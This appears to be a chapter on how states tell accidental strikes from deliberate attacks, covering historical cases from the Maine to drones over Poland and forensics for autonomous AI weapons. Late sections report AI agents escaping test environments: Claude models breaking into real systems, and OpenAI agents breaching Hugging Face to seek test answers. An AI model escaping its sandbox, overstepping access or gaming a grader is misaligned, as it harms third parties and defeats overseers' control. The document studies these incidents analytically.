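In his message asking Congress for authority to intervene in Cuba, President William McKinley argued that Spain had shown it could not keep a visiting warship safe in its own harbour, whoever was responsible for sinking the USS Maine. He did not accuse Spain of sinking it. A government that argues this way can go to war without settling the question of intent.

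On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats nearby, and its crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The ship's Aegis system, which uses radars and computers to track many targets at once and guide missiles to them, had recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code. The US Navy's inquiry found that the equipment had worked, and suggested that crew members under stress had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

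The United States admitted the shootdown the same day, but at first it wrongly reported that the airliner was descending and outside its normal corridor. Iran called the attack deliberate. President Ronald Reagan expressed regret but called the shot a proper defensive action, and the ship's captain later received a medal for his service. In 1996 the United States settled Iran's case at the International Court of Justice and agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families.

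Iran did not openly strike back at American forces. Some of its leaders misread the accident and feared that the United States was about to join the Iran–Iraq war in earnest. Two weeks after the airliner was shot down, Iran accepted a ceasefire that it had resisted for a year. Historians disagree about how much the shootdown influenced that decision.

On the night of 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists. The bombs hit the coordinates they had been given. The United States said the CIA had meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms-procurement office a few hundred metres away but had worked out its position incorrectly from a map. The databases that should have revealed the mistake still listed the embassy at its old address.

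NATO admitted within a day that it had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake in May 1999, and President Bill Clinton apologised. China rejected the explanation and suspended military contacts, while crowds stoned the US embassy in Beijing. China had some grounds for suspicion, since the CIA's director testified that this was the only target his agency had proposed in the campaign. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others in 2000, and the United States paid compensation for the dead and the building. China has still not accepted that the bombing was an accident.

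Iranian and Chinese officials both argued that American equipment was too good for such a mistake. In the earlier calculation, this means setting the malfunction rate, *m*, close to zero. The Chinese had evidence to the contrary, because NATO aircraft had hit a passenger train and a convoy of refugees in Yugoslavia only weeks before. But those were errors by pilots looking at moving targets, while the embassy was a building that diplomats visited, at an address anyone could look up. The precision of the bombs made the bombing look less like an accident. Precise bombs will still hit the wrong building if somebody has picked the wrong target, but a victim can see only what was hit, not how the target was chosen.

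### Errors that the victim accepted or let pass

In October 1904, a Russian fleet on its way to fight Japan opened fire on British trawlers near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea. Its officers had heard rumours that Japanese torpedo boats were waiting there to attack them. The Russians sank one trawler and killed two fishermen. British newspapers demanded action, King Edward VII called the attack an outrage, and Royal Navy cruisers shadowed the Russian ships. Tsar Nicholas II sent his regrets within days, but the Russian admiral insisted that torpedo boats had been there.

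France, which was Russia's ally and had just settled its own quarrels with Britain, helped the two governments agree to an international inquiry. Admirals from five countries heard witnesses in Paris. In February 1905 the commission reported that there had been no torpedo boats and that nothing had justified opening fire. Russia paid £66,000. In the confusion the Russian ships had also shelled each other, killing a chaplain on the cruiser Aurora. This gave the British strong evidence that the Russians had panicked rather than planned to attack fishermen.

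An Iraqi jet hit the US frigate Stark with two Exocet missiles in the Persian Gulf on 17 May 1987, killing 37 sailors. Iraq apologised within two days and said the pilot had mistaken the ship for an Iranian vessel inside the war zone. The Americans insisted that the Stark had been outside it. Iraq never let US investigators question the pilot, but the United States accepted the apology, and Reagan called Iran the real villain. Washington was helping Iraq in its war with Iran at the time, so a deliberate Iraqi attack would have made little sense, and a quarrel with Iraq would have been inconvenient. The navy's inquiry focused on why the ship had failed to defend itself.

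India and Pakistan had much less reason to trust each other. On 9 March 2022, at 6.43 in the evening, Pakistan's air defence centre picked up a fast object over India. It suddenly turned towards Pakistan, flew 124 km into the country and came down near the town of Mian Channu at 6.50. It damaged property but hurt nobody. The object was reportedly a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, and Pakistan said it was unarmed.

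India waited two days before saying that "a technical malfunction" had caused an accidental firing. Pakistan protested, mocked India's technical competence and demanded a joint investigation. India held its own inquiry instead, which attributed the firing to human error rather than a malfunction and blamed three air force officers for departing from standard procedures. India dismissed the officers in August. Pakistan rejected the inquiry's finding too, arguing that India was using individual mistakes to cover up systemic faults in how it handled strategic weapons. The United States said it had no indication that the launch was anything but an accident.

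Pakistan's protests show that a victim can accept one part of an explanation and reject another. Pakistan doubted that India had told the whole truth about the cause, and held India responsible, but did not treat the missile as the start of an attack. The officers watching the radar had seen one missile with nothing following it. If India had wanted to start a war, or even to punish Pakistan, it would hardly have fired one unarmed missile at a small town in Punjab.

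A missile killed two men at a grain dryer in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border, on 15 November 2022. Russia was bombarding Ukraine heavily that day. The Polish foreign ministry said the missile was Russian-made, and President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine said Russia had struck Poland. But both Russia and Ukraine used that type of missile, the S-300. Poland's president, Andrzej Duda, said that night that there was no evidence of who had fired it, and President Joe Biden thought it was unlikely to have come from Russia. The next day, Duda called the strike a tragic accident.

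Ukraine had fired the missile at an incoming Russian one. It missed, and according to a Polish presidential official, its self-destruct mechanism failed. Zelenskyy first said he had no doubt the missile was not Ukrainian, and later that nobody knew for sure. Polish prosecutors concluded in September 2023 that the missile was a Ukrainian S-300 that had gone out of control, and said Ukraine had not cooperated with them. In 2025 Duda agreed with an interviewer that Zelenskyy had, in a manner of speaking, pressed him to blame Russia, and said he had seen this as an attempt to draw Poland into the war.

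Once Poland knew the missile was Ukrainian, it needed almost no other evidence to conclude that the strike was unintended, because Ukraine depended on Poland for supplies and had no reason to bomb a Polish village. In the undersea case, learning that the drones belong to a rival makes the neighbour more likely to think the attack was deliberate.

### Russian drones over Poland

Between about 11.30 p.m. on 9 September 2025 and 6.30 the next morning, a large group of Russian drones flew into Poland during an attack on Ukraine. Allied aircraft shot down up to four, and four airports closed. Poland asked for consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, which a member can invoke when it feels threatened. NATO started a new operation to guard its eastern flank, but no member attacked Russia in response.

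Governments disagreed about whether Russia had meant to send drones into Poland. Poland told the UN Security Council that it knew this was no mistake, and Germany's defence minister said that someone had plainly set the drones on that course. President Donald Trump said that it could have been a mistake, but the Polish government publicly rejected that suggestion. Belarus, Russia's ally, had warned Poland during the night that drones were straying because of electronic jamming. Russia's representative said that the drones used in that night's attack had a range of no more than 700 km and could not have reached Poland. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, which weakens both.

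Polish military prosecutors have closed their inquiry into the September 2025 drone flights into Poland without identifying who ordered or directed them, according to the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *30 dronów wleciało do Polski we wrześniu 2025 r. Kto kierował nalotem?* (2026). The prosecutors counted more than 30 drones in 27 places, well above the 19 or 21 airspace violations that officials first announced. The drones were Gerberas, a cheap model that Russia often uses as a decoy. They took off from mobile launchers in the Russian regions of Bryansk, Kursk and Belgorod and from occupied territory, and some crossed Belarus.

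Most of the case file is secret, including the part on whether the drones had strayed. Rzeczpospolita reports that investigators lean towards thinking Russia sent them to test Polish procedures and make NATO and Ukraine use up missiles. This is the best available indication of what the inquiry found, but it relies on the newspaper's sources, not a published finding.

The number of drones that entered Poland is weaker evidence of a plan than it looks, because drones that fly through the same jamming, or follow the same faulty route file, don't go astray independently. Ukraine counted more than 400 drones in the wider attack that night. If each had a 1 per cent chance of straying into Poland independently of the others, about four would have arrived, and 30 would have been practically impossible. A victim that assumes independence when the errors share a cause will overestimate the probability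 of intent.

Distance is better evidence. One drone came down at Mniszków, in central Poland, at least 750 km from any of the launch areas that the prosecutors identified. Published estimates put the decoy version's range at no more than about 600 km. Jamming can divert a drone but cannot add fuel, so somebody had probably prepared these drones for an unusually long flight. That fits a planned incursion, but also a plan to keep them circling over western Ukraine for hours.

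Other clues are weaker than they seem. Most of the drones carried no explosives, which Russia's representative cited in its defence, but a government might send unarmed drones either to test its neighbour's defences or as decoys to Ukraine. Some contained Polish SIM cards, which could have let them use Polish mobile networks. But a Polish card can also roam in Ukraine, and according to a Ukrainian website, modems with Polish and Lithuanian cards had already turned up in Russian drones two months earlier.

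The most visible damage was a wrecked house in the village of Wyryki, which officials initially counted among the effects of the incursion. Rzeczpospolita was the first to reveal that a missile fired at a drone by a Dutch F-35 had hit the house. In the hours when a victim is deciding how to respond, it can therefore misjudge even how much harm a rival has caused.

### Later stray drones

In March and May 2026, several Ukrainian drones sent to attack Russian oil ports on the Baltic strayed into Finland and the Baltic states, all NATO members, reportedly because of jamming. The incursions contributed to a political crisis in Latvia that ended with the prime minister's resignation, but nobody there suspected Ukraine of attacking.

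In June a French jet on a NATO mission shot down a drone over Latvia (Sytas and Laizans, 2026, *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace*). In August a NATO fighter shot down another over Romania. A NATO spokesman said that it appeared to be Russian but that the details were still under investigation (The Jerusalem Post, *Suspected Russian drone shot down in NATO airspace in Romania*). The fighter shot it down before anyone had established even its origin. The threshold for doing this can be low, because destroying an unmanned drone over one's own territory kills nobody if the wreckage falls in a field.

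In September 2026, a drone linked to Russia nearly hit a plane carrying Zelenskyy to Norway, according to the Norwegian prime minister (KUNC, *Russian drones suspected of infiltrating NATO airspace*, 2026). Days later, NATO jets shot down a drone that had entered Lithuania (ABC News, *NATO jets shoot down drone over Lithuania and Russian ship fires flares*, 2026). Lithuania then reported that the drone had been carrying explosives (Nerozzi, *Russian hybrid attacks ramp up across Europe*, 2026).

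The explosives made the drone more dangerous, but they are weak evidence of where it was supposed to go, because Russia sends armed drones at Ukraine every week. The near miss with the president's plane is more suspicious, since few stray drones would come that close by chance, but it does not show that anyone was aiming at the plane.

A government has to decide whether to judge each new case alone or as part of a series. A Russian campaign to test NATO would produce a series of small intrusions, but so would a long war beside NATO's borders in which both armies jam each other's navigation. A victim should therefore revise its estimate of *d*, the rate of deliberate attacks, only to the extent that the incidents differ from what jamming would produce. Stray Ukrainian drones are a useful comparison because they show what drones do near those borders when their owner doesn't want to attack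 NATO.

### What separates the cases

| Incident | First reading | Evidence at the time | Explanation offered | Response | Later findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USS Maine, 1898 | Many Americans blamed Spain | Keel bent upwards | Spain: explosion inside the ship | War | Coal fire or mine, still unsettled |
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Iran: deliberate | Airliner climbing on a scheduled route | US: crew took it for a fighter | Protest and a court case | Crew misread correct data |
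| Belgrade embassy, 1999 | China: deliberate | Five precise hits | US: wrong building | Protests, military contacts suspended | CIA disciplined seven officers; China unconvinced |
| Dogger Bank, 1904 | British press: an outrage | Only trawlers hit, and Russian ships | Russian admiral: torpedo boats | Naval pursuit, then an inquiry | No torpedo boats |
| USS Stark, 1987 | US: probably an error | Radar track of an Iraqi jet | Iraq: mistaken for an Iranian vessel | Apology accepted | Ship had not defended itself |
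| BrahMos missile, 2022 | Pakistan: a dangerous violation | Radar track of one missile | India: technical malfunction | Protest | India blamed three officers |
| Przewodów, 2022 | Ukraine: a Russian strike; Poland unsure | Fragments of an S-300 | Ukraine denied firing it | Consultations with allies | Stray Ukrainian missile |
| Drones over Poland, 2025 | Poland: deliberate; US president: perhaps a mistake | Flight paths and wreckage | Belarus: jamming; Russia: out of range | Some shot down, NATO patrols | Inquiry closed, motive secret |

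The number of deaths probably matters more for how much a public wants retaliation than for whether its government believes the attack was deliberate, as the survey about the collision of two aircraft also suggested. The two deadliest incidents, the Maine and Flight 655, were among those taken for deliberate. But China never forgave the United States for killing three journalists, even though the United States forgave Iraq for killing 37 sailors.

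Admitting the error quickly did not reliably help. The United States made the two fastest admissions, after Flight 655 and the Belgrade bombing, but Iran disbelieved the first and China the second. India took two days to admit its error, and Pakistan still did not fire back. Ukraine denied firing the missile that hit Przewodów, but Poland called it an accident anyway. Quick admissions may still have prevented worse reactions. But the American statement about Flight 655 was quick partly because nobody had checked it, and Iran could see that parts of it were false.

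The victim's own tracking data could also support or undermine the owner's explanation. Pakistan's radar confirmed that only one missile had come, which supported India's account. Iran knew that its airliner had been climbing on its normal route, which contradicted the American account. The owner's explanation needs to fit what the victim already knows, including facts that don't come from radar, such as the location of China's embassy.

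Prior relations explain more about which countries believed a strike was a mistake. Britain, the United States and Poland each had reasons to think the other side did not want to attack them. Russia was already losing a war in Asia in 1904 and was in no position to fight Britain too, Iraq needed American help, and Ukraine needed Polish help. By contrast, Iran had been fighting the US Navy on and off for months, and China strongly opposed the NATO campaign in which its embassy was bombed. Pakistan is the exception. It had fought several wars with India, but the attack looked too small and pointless to be worth ordering, even for a bitter enemy.

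A government may also call an attack an error because it does not want to fight. Showing this requires evidence of the motive other than the peaceful outcome itself. In the case of Iraq's apology, Washington had a motive to accept it because it was already on Iraq's side before the attack. Another such case may be Britain's public acceptance that a malfunction caused a Russian fighter to release a missile near a British aircraft in 2022.

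Public statements are also a poor guide to action. Iran and China said that the United States had attacked them on purpose, but neither sent forces against it. Both were much weaker than the United States and could have lost more than they gained by retaliating. Of the three attacks that victims took for deliberate, only the Maine led to war, and in that case the victim was the stronger country. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the retaliation threshold. They also suggest that a malfunction is most dangerous when it hits a state that expects to win a war.

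### Have accidents ever caused wars?

Many historians would say the danger is exaggerated because accidents hardly ever cause wars. Marc Trachtenberg was sceptical when he examined the question of "accidental war" in 2000. The usual example is the First World War, in which mobilisation plans supposedly forced unwilling governments to fight. Trachtenberg has argued that the leaders of 1914 understood what mobilisation meant and chose it anyway. Quackenbush (2023), in *The problem with accidental war*, likewise cites modern research that the war began by deliberate choice, and criticises theories of deterrence and bargaining for still relying on the idea that a crisis can turn into war without anyone choosing it.

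The military historian Michael Howard wrote in 1984 that if history contained any accidental wars, he had yet to find them. He thought states go to war because their leaders reason about power, often too much, and see dangers long before they arrive. In *The Myth of Accidental Wars*, Pottinger and Turpin (2024) rely on the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who examined nearly every war from the seventeenth century to the twentieth and found it hard to name an accidental one. They argue that a mishap can be a pretext for war but not a cause, and point out that neither the Belgrade bombing nor the 2001 collision of a Chinese fighter with an American spy plane made war a serious possibility.

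Turpin and Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, also think that the fear of accidents does harm. If Washington fears that a collision could start a war, Beijing can fly dangerously close to American planes in the hope of keeping them away. They offer this as a conceivable explanation of China's behaviour and give no direct evidence of Chinese thinking. But the incentive exists, and a state that fielded unpredictable autonomous weapons could exploit the same fear.

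Leaders often hold back. CNAS's *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024) gives the example of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, when Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane and the United States did not retaliate. President John F. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier to strike back in such a case. Kennedy did not know that Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission, which emerged only much later, so his restraint did not depend on reading the intent correctly. He could see that a mistake might end in nuclear war, so his threshold for retaliating was very high.

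This record is good evidence that a malfunction does not lead to war automatically. What else it shows depends partly on what "accidental" means. Howard contrasts ordinary wars with one "begun by mistake and continued with no political purpose". If the neighbour concludes that its rival ordered the sinking of its two warships, and bombs the drones' base to prevent more attacks, the war that follows begins with a careful decision and has a clear purpose. It would not count as accidental under Howard's definition, even though it would not have happened without the malfunction. Howard's own account, in which leaders act on dangers that they "believe that they can discern", is consistent with leaders acting on a danger that does not exist.

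There are also few cases. Excluding the Maine, whose cause is unknown, and the drones over Poland, which may have been deliberate, six errors remain, and none led to war. Even if each had carried a 39 per cent chance of war, all six would have passed peacefully about one time in twenty. The true chance is probably far lower, since many smaller incidents ended without war and were forgotten. But most of those incidents did not kill foreign sailors or destroy an embassy, so they are weaker evidence about an attack like the one the neighbour has suffered.

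Leaders in these cases usually had time to investigate. The Dogger Bank commission took two months to hear evidence and reach a finding, and Polish prosecutors took ten months over the Przewodów strike. Neither victim expected a second attack within hours, so neither was forced to act first. Time does not guarantee peace, since Americans grew angrier during part of the ten weeks they had after the Maine exploded. But a government that fears more attacks from the same fleet of drones may feel unable to wait.

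Investigators could also question the people involved, or at least demand to. Russian officers gave evidence in Paris, the crew of the Vincennes explained what they thought they had seen, and India could name the three officers it held responsible. Iraq's refusal to produce its pilot was suspicious because there was a pilot who could have answered questions. If an undersea drone picked its own target, there would be no one who could explain the decision.

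The distinction between a pretext and a cause is less clear than Pottinger and Turpin make it. Howard describes the American war against Spain in 1898 as "swaggering aggression", and Americans had quarrelled with Spain over Cuba for years. On that view, the explosion of the Maine was only an excuse. But McKinley had been reluctant to fight, and the explosion made it much harder for him to resist Congress and the newspapers. No one can know whether the United States would have gone to war without it. And if a government needs a pretext before its public will support a war, an incident that supplies one makes war more likely. More autonomous weapons on patrol would mean more mishaps that such a government could use.

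Few scholars have looked for accidental wars among the conflicts between the United States and Native nations, but *Do Accidental Wars Happen?* finds evidence that three from the nineteenth century may have been accidental: the Black Hawk War, the Cayuse War and the Hualapai War. It concludes that scholars should be less confident that accidental wars don't happen, and that policymakers should be careful, especially in new domains.

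The Cayuse War, in what is now the north-west of the United States, is the closest parallel to the neighbour's problem. In 1847 measles killed a large part of the Cayuse people, while most of the settlers who caught it recovered. Nobody had planned the deaths, but many Cayuse came to believe that Marcus Whitman, a missionary and doctor, was poisoning his patients. Cayuse men killed Whitman, his wife and eleven others, and the settlers went to war. The growing number of settlers had already made the Cayuse suspicious, so here too historians can't fully separate the effects of an old quarrel from those of a misreading.

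### The machines involved

Machines had no part in the decision to fire in the Dogger Bank incident, and if Spaniards did mine the Maine, they used the simplest kind of automatic weapon. Every case from the 1980s onwards involves automation, but its role varies.

The Aegis system on the Vincennes displayed the airliner's altitude correctly, but it did not show prominently whether the plane was climbing or descending. Crew members had to work that out by comparing successive readings under pressure, and they got it wrong. The captain gave the order to fire. Better automation might have saved the plane, so the case is poor evidence that machines start wars.

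The Stark carried Phalanx, an automatic gun that can find and shoot down incoming missiles, but the crew had left the gun on standby. In automatic mode, it might have stopped the Exocets, which homed in on the ship with their own radar after the pilot released them. After the attack, the navy pressed its captains to defend their ships sooner. The Vincennes shot down Flight 655 less than fourteen months later.

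The bombs that hit the Belgrade embassy steered themselves to a point that people had chosen. The BrahMos also guided itself, but if India's inquiry is right, human error caused its launch. At Przewodów a mechanism failed when the S-300 missed its target and did not destroy itself. The Gerberas over Poland flew by autopilot, possibly with help from mobile networks, and there is no public evidence that any of them selected a target.

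No clear case is publicly known in which a state mistook the malfunction of a rival's AI weapon for a deliberate attack. The BrahMos incident involved two hostile nuclear powers, but apparently no malfunction. The missile that hit Przewodów did malfunction, but it belonged to a country friendly to the one it hit. Software did not choose the target in either case, so investigators could work with radar tracks, missile fragments and launch crews, and did not have to reconstruct how a trained model had classified its target.

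## Finding out what caused an AI weapon to fire

With no launch crew to question, investigators of the undersea sinking would have to use records and wreckage to work out whether somebody ordered the attack, the drones malfunctioned, or a third state interfered with them. According to *FALC* (2026), a research agenda for AI forensics (the investigation of AI systems after something goes wrong), investigators can attribute an AI system's malicious act to a person only if they know what caused the system to act. Knowing the cause becomes more important as systems grow more autonomous, because their actions no longer follow directly from one user's instruction.

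### What the victim can collect

The victim knows the pattern of the attack almost at once. Suppose a drone fires one missile at an empty barge. A government that wanted to hurt its neighbour would rarely pick that target, so perhaps 1 per cent of ordered attacks would look like this, compared with 20 per cent of malfunctions (both figures are invented). If the odds that the attack was deliberate were 2.5 to 1 before considering the pattern, as in the earlier illustration, the probability that it was deliberate falls from 0.71 to 0.11.

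Now suppose that six drones fire within a minute at the neighbour's naval headquarters, coastal radars and fuel depot. If 30 per cent of ordered attacks would look like this but only 1 per cent of malfunctions would, the probability that the attack was deliberate rises to 0.99.

That 1 per cent would be reasonable for crewed ships, since six crews are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same minute. Six drones might all make the same mistake at once, because they run the same model and may share sonar data. If their owner has loaded a list of valuable wartime targets, one false alarm could launch the whole planned attack. If 10 per cent of malfunctions would look like this, the probability that the attack was deliberate is only 0.88. That is still above a retaliation threshold of 0.5, but below the 0.95 that might suit a nuclear power.

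Timing is limited evidence of whether the owner intended the attack. If the drones fired seconds after the warships crossed a line on the chart, software probably chose the moment, since a commander ashore would have needed longer to receive a report and reply. But the owner could have set the drones weeks earlier to sink anything that crossed the line. Some of the best recordings of those seconds may also have sunk with the ships.

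Wreckage can show whose missile it was, and a recovered processor, like the one from the Zaporizhzhia drone, can show that the weapon was able to choose targets, but not who decided to use that ability, who set its limits, or whether they knew about a fault. The neighbour's divers would probably learn even less, because they would recover only missile parts, while the computer that decided to fire is aboard a drone still on patrol. The neighbour could try to capture the drone, but the owner might treat that as an attack, and the drone might fire again.

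As in the Belgrade bombing, a precise hit does not show how the attacker chose the target. Early in the 2026 US war with Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed 165 people, according to The National's *AI at war in Iran* (2026). The school had once been a military base. One expert told the newspaper that an AI error was possible, but hard to establish without knowing what intelligence had gone into the targeting system. Another expert, quoted in Air Force Times, also had no inside knowledge but thought the missile had almost certainly gone to the coordinates it was given. Former military officials later blamed people for supplying old data to Maven, the Pentagon's targeting platform.

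Intercepted communications come closest to direct evidence of intent, but they depend on people talking. On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007, which had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people aboard. Japanese listening posts recorded the pilot reporting that he had destroyed the target. The United States accused the Soviet Union of knowingly destroying an airliner and played the recording at the UN Security Council within a week. The recording proved that the pilot had fired on purpose, but US intelligence analysts later concluded that the Soviets had probably mistaken the plane for a spy aircraft.

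An autonomous drone can fire without contacting a controller, so the neighbour may have no messages to intercept even if somebody planned the attack. Conversations after the attack could be more useful. If the neighbour hears the rival's admirals asking each other what happened, that is good evidence of a malfunction, unless the admirals know the neighbour is listening.

The weapon's owner holds most of the evidence about the cause. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, illustrate the problem with an invented AI financial assistant that starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The company that built the model can trace the behaviour to poisoned training data with high confidence. The firm that uses the assistant has logs and instructions but not the model itself, so it reaches its conclusion with medium confidence. An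 outside regulator sees only the harmful outputs and can't tell whether the fault lies in the model or in what people fed it. The neighbour is in the regulator's position. Dehghantanha and Homayoun have not tested their scheme on a set of real investigations, but it is easy to believe their main point, that the evidence that best explains an incident is often the hardest for the victim to get.

### What the owner can collect

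Investigators could use a good log to answer many of the neighbour's questions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a paper on robots and other physical AI systems, recommends recording the software version, the current task, the sensor readings, the actions the system proposed and carried out, and who or what authorised them. For the undersea drones, the authorisation record matters most, because it should show whether a person ordered the missile launch or the software launched the missiles based on its own classification.

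The owner would want to compare several records:

| Record | Ordered attack | Malfunction | Interference by a third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command log | A command to fire, or earlier instructions that covered these ships | No command, only a classification as hostile | No command, or one from an unknown sender |
| Model on the drone | Same as the tested version | Usually the same as the tested version | Different, if the tampering came after testing |
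| Training data | Nothing unusual, or examples chosen to cause such attacks | Gaps or careless labels | False labels that an outsider planted |
| Mission settings | Set to permit the attack | Unchanged, or badly chosen | Possibly changed without authority |
| Orders to other forces | Preparations for retaliation | Surprise, then orders to stop | Surprise, then orders to stop |

None of these records is enough by itself to establish the cause. For example, a model that matches the tested version could still have been trained on sabotaged data.

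Mission settings can help investigators identify a disobedient officer if the system records who changed them. They can also show that a commander accepted a higher risk of a mistaken attack without ordering one, which falls between an order and a malfunction. For example, an admiral might let drones fire on weaker evidence during a tense week, and the drones might then sink two harmless ships.

Sometimes the owner has not kept the records. A US airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, and a senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. When Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated, a military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether the military had used AI in specific strikes. A government that cannot tell whether it used AI in a strike could not answer a foreign victim's questions about it,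 even if it wanted to.

Evidence can also disappear after the attack. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that an AI system may overwrite its working memory almost immediately, so investigators need software that was already recording it. An undersea drone may have to surface or return to port before anyone can read its log.

The owner would want to repair the rest of the fleet as soon as possible, and could destroy evidence by doing so. The European Union's AI Act addresses this conflict for civilian systems. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that a company must investigate a serious incident, but must inform the authorities before it changes the system in a way that might affect a later study of the causes. The Act doesn't specify which records the investigation should use, and its duty to keep logs doesn't apply until December 2027. Although the Act exempts military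 systems, a navy could similarly preserve evidence by copying the software on every drone before changing it.

States have discussed traceability in UN talks on autonomous weapons. Before the March 2026 session, some participants complained that the draft text left out previously agreed language on traceability, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks.

When two fleets provoke each other, each navy holds only half of the record. *AUDITA* (2026) proposes certified records for working out which of several autonomous systems caused harm. It builds on an older proposal that robots should carry flight recorders for accident investigators. If both fleets' clocks were synchronized, investigators could put the sonar pulses, jamming, warning shots and missiles in order. But the rival navies would have to agree to combine their logs, and doing so would reveal how their drones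 fight.

### When the owner cannot explain the error

With complete records, the owner's engineers could feed the drones' sonar recordings back into the same version of the model. If the model again classified the two warships as attackers, the engineers would know that the software could have caused the attack without a command. They might still not know why it classified them that way.

Developers of civilian AI have had difficulty finding out why their own models misbehaved. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an April 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. OpenAI had the model, its training data and a record of the changes, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, "may have played a part" in combination.

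In 2026, Anthropic had to revise its explanation of why its Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. The tests' instructions wrongly said that the models had no internet access. In July, Anthropic mainly blamed the test setup, partly because the models' written reasoning stated that they were in a simulation. In September, it concluded that this reasoning had been biased towards seeing the tests as a simulation. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026) points out that nobody changed their mind about which models had broken in, only about why.

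Lemieux and Abouzeid found the same gap in other cases. They rated the evidence for 16 incidents or groups of incidents, and in 13 they were highly confident that an AI agent had taken the actions. They were highly confident about why the agent had taken them in only one, an economics experiment. They could study only incidents that somebody had noticed and disclosed, so these proportions may not hold for AI incidents in general.

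The neighbour's immediate decision depends less on why the model made the error than on whether anyone wanted the attack. A successful replay doesn't settle either question. If the owner had deliberately trained the drones to attack warships in innocent passage, the replay would give the same result. Test records would help. If the navy had tested the drones on harmless warships and marked every attack as a failure, it probably didn't want the drones to sink any.

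The reason does matter for what happens next. Until the engineers understand the fault, neither government can be confident that a repair will work.

### RAND's exercise with an unknown attacker

Finding the cause is much harder when a government has to respond at the same time. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. In each two-hour run, 11 to 14 players acted as the US president's senior national security advisers. Of the 50 players, 17 were current or former US officials and the rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations.

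In the scenario, a cyberattack on autonomous vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and other countries reported similar attacks. The organisers did not tell the players who was responsible. After the players gave their advice, the scenario moved forward a week, and they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

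Before they knew this, their advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to stop it from spreading. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilise against China and seek its close cooperation at the same time. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive responses.

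The players wanted a quick way to identify an AI agent's owner and a way to tell an accidental attack from an intentional one. They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening critical infrastructure defences and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised.

The exercise shows what the players wanted to know, but not how well they would have judged the evidence, because the organisers deliberately withheld the answer and then supplied it themselves. Smith and colleagues summarise the discussions without counting how many players favoured each response, so the results can't show how likely a real government would be to choose wrongly.

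Two findings also apply to weapons: the right response depends on the cause, and some precautions suit every cause. For example, the neighbour could move its other warships out of the drones' range and warn merchant ships while it investigates. But RAND's players did not know whose agents had attacked, while the neighbour will probably know whose missiles sank its ships and need to find out why they were fired. Victims of cyberattacks may also have more evidence to examine than the neighbour, because the hacked computers can hold a record of what the attackers did.

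In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) describe a related difficulty in three exercises they ran in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during cyberattacks that criminals launched with a fictional AI model. The players spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They could not independently assess the model, so they depended on what its developer chose to tell them. The neighbour would similarly depend on what the drones' owner, a rival, chose to tell it.

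### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, had to investigate an attack by AI agents without knowing whose they were. The attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that it had used AI to reconstruct the intrusion from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But the company did not know which AI model had driven the attack. It wrote about an "attacker" who might be using either a commercial model with its safeguards disabled or a freely available one, and it notified law enforcement.

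On 21 July, OpenAI announced the agents were its own. They had escaped from a closed test environment and broken into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said the same day that he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Hugging Face had therefore reconstructed thousands of the agents' actions but still had to learn from their owner that nobody had sent them to attack it. The two companies were not enemies, so the explanation was easier to accept than it would be between hostile states.

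The companies' first accounts also differed. OpenAI said the agents had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face said they had got in through a malicious dataset. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* recounts that Hugging Face later corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and what part third parties played. The agents' reasons remain in dispute. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to cheat on the test, while the research group METR found that they most often joined in out of curiosity about the scoring program. OpenAI found that most already had the right answer but, in their written reasoning, assumed the grader would also check their method.

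### Whether attribution is getting harder

Generous, Cook and Pruet of Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States warn in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that AI could make it impossible to say with confidence who carried out an attack. They think AI might help attackers build weapons that are very hard to trace, such as sophisticated cyberattacks and slow-acting biological weapons. Missiles are easier to trace because they leave physical parts behind.

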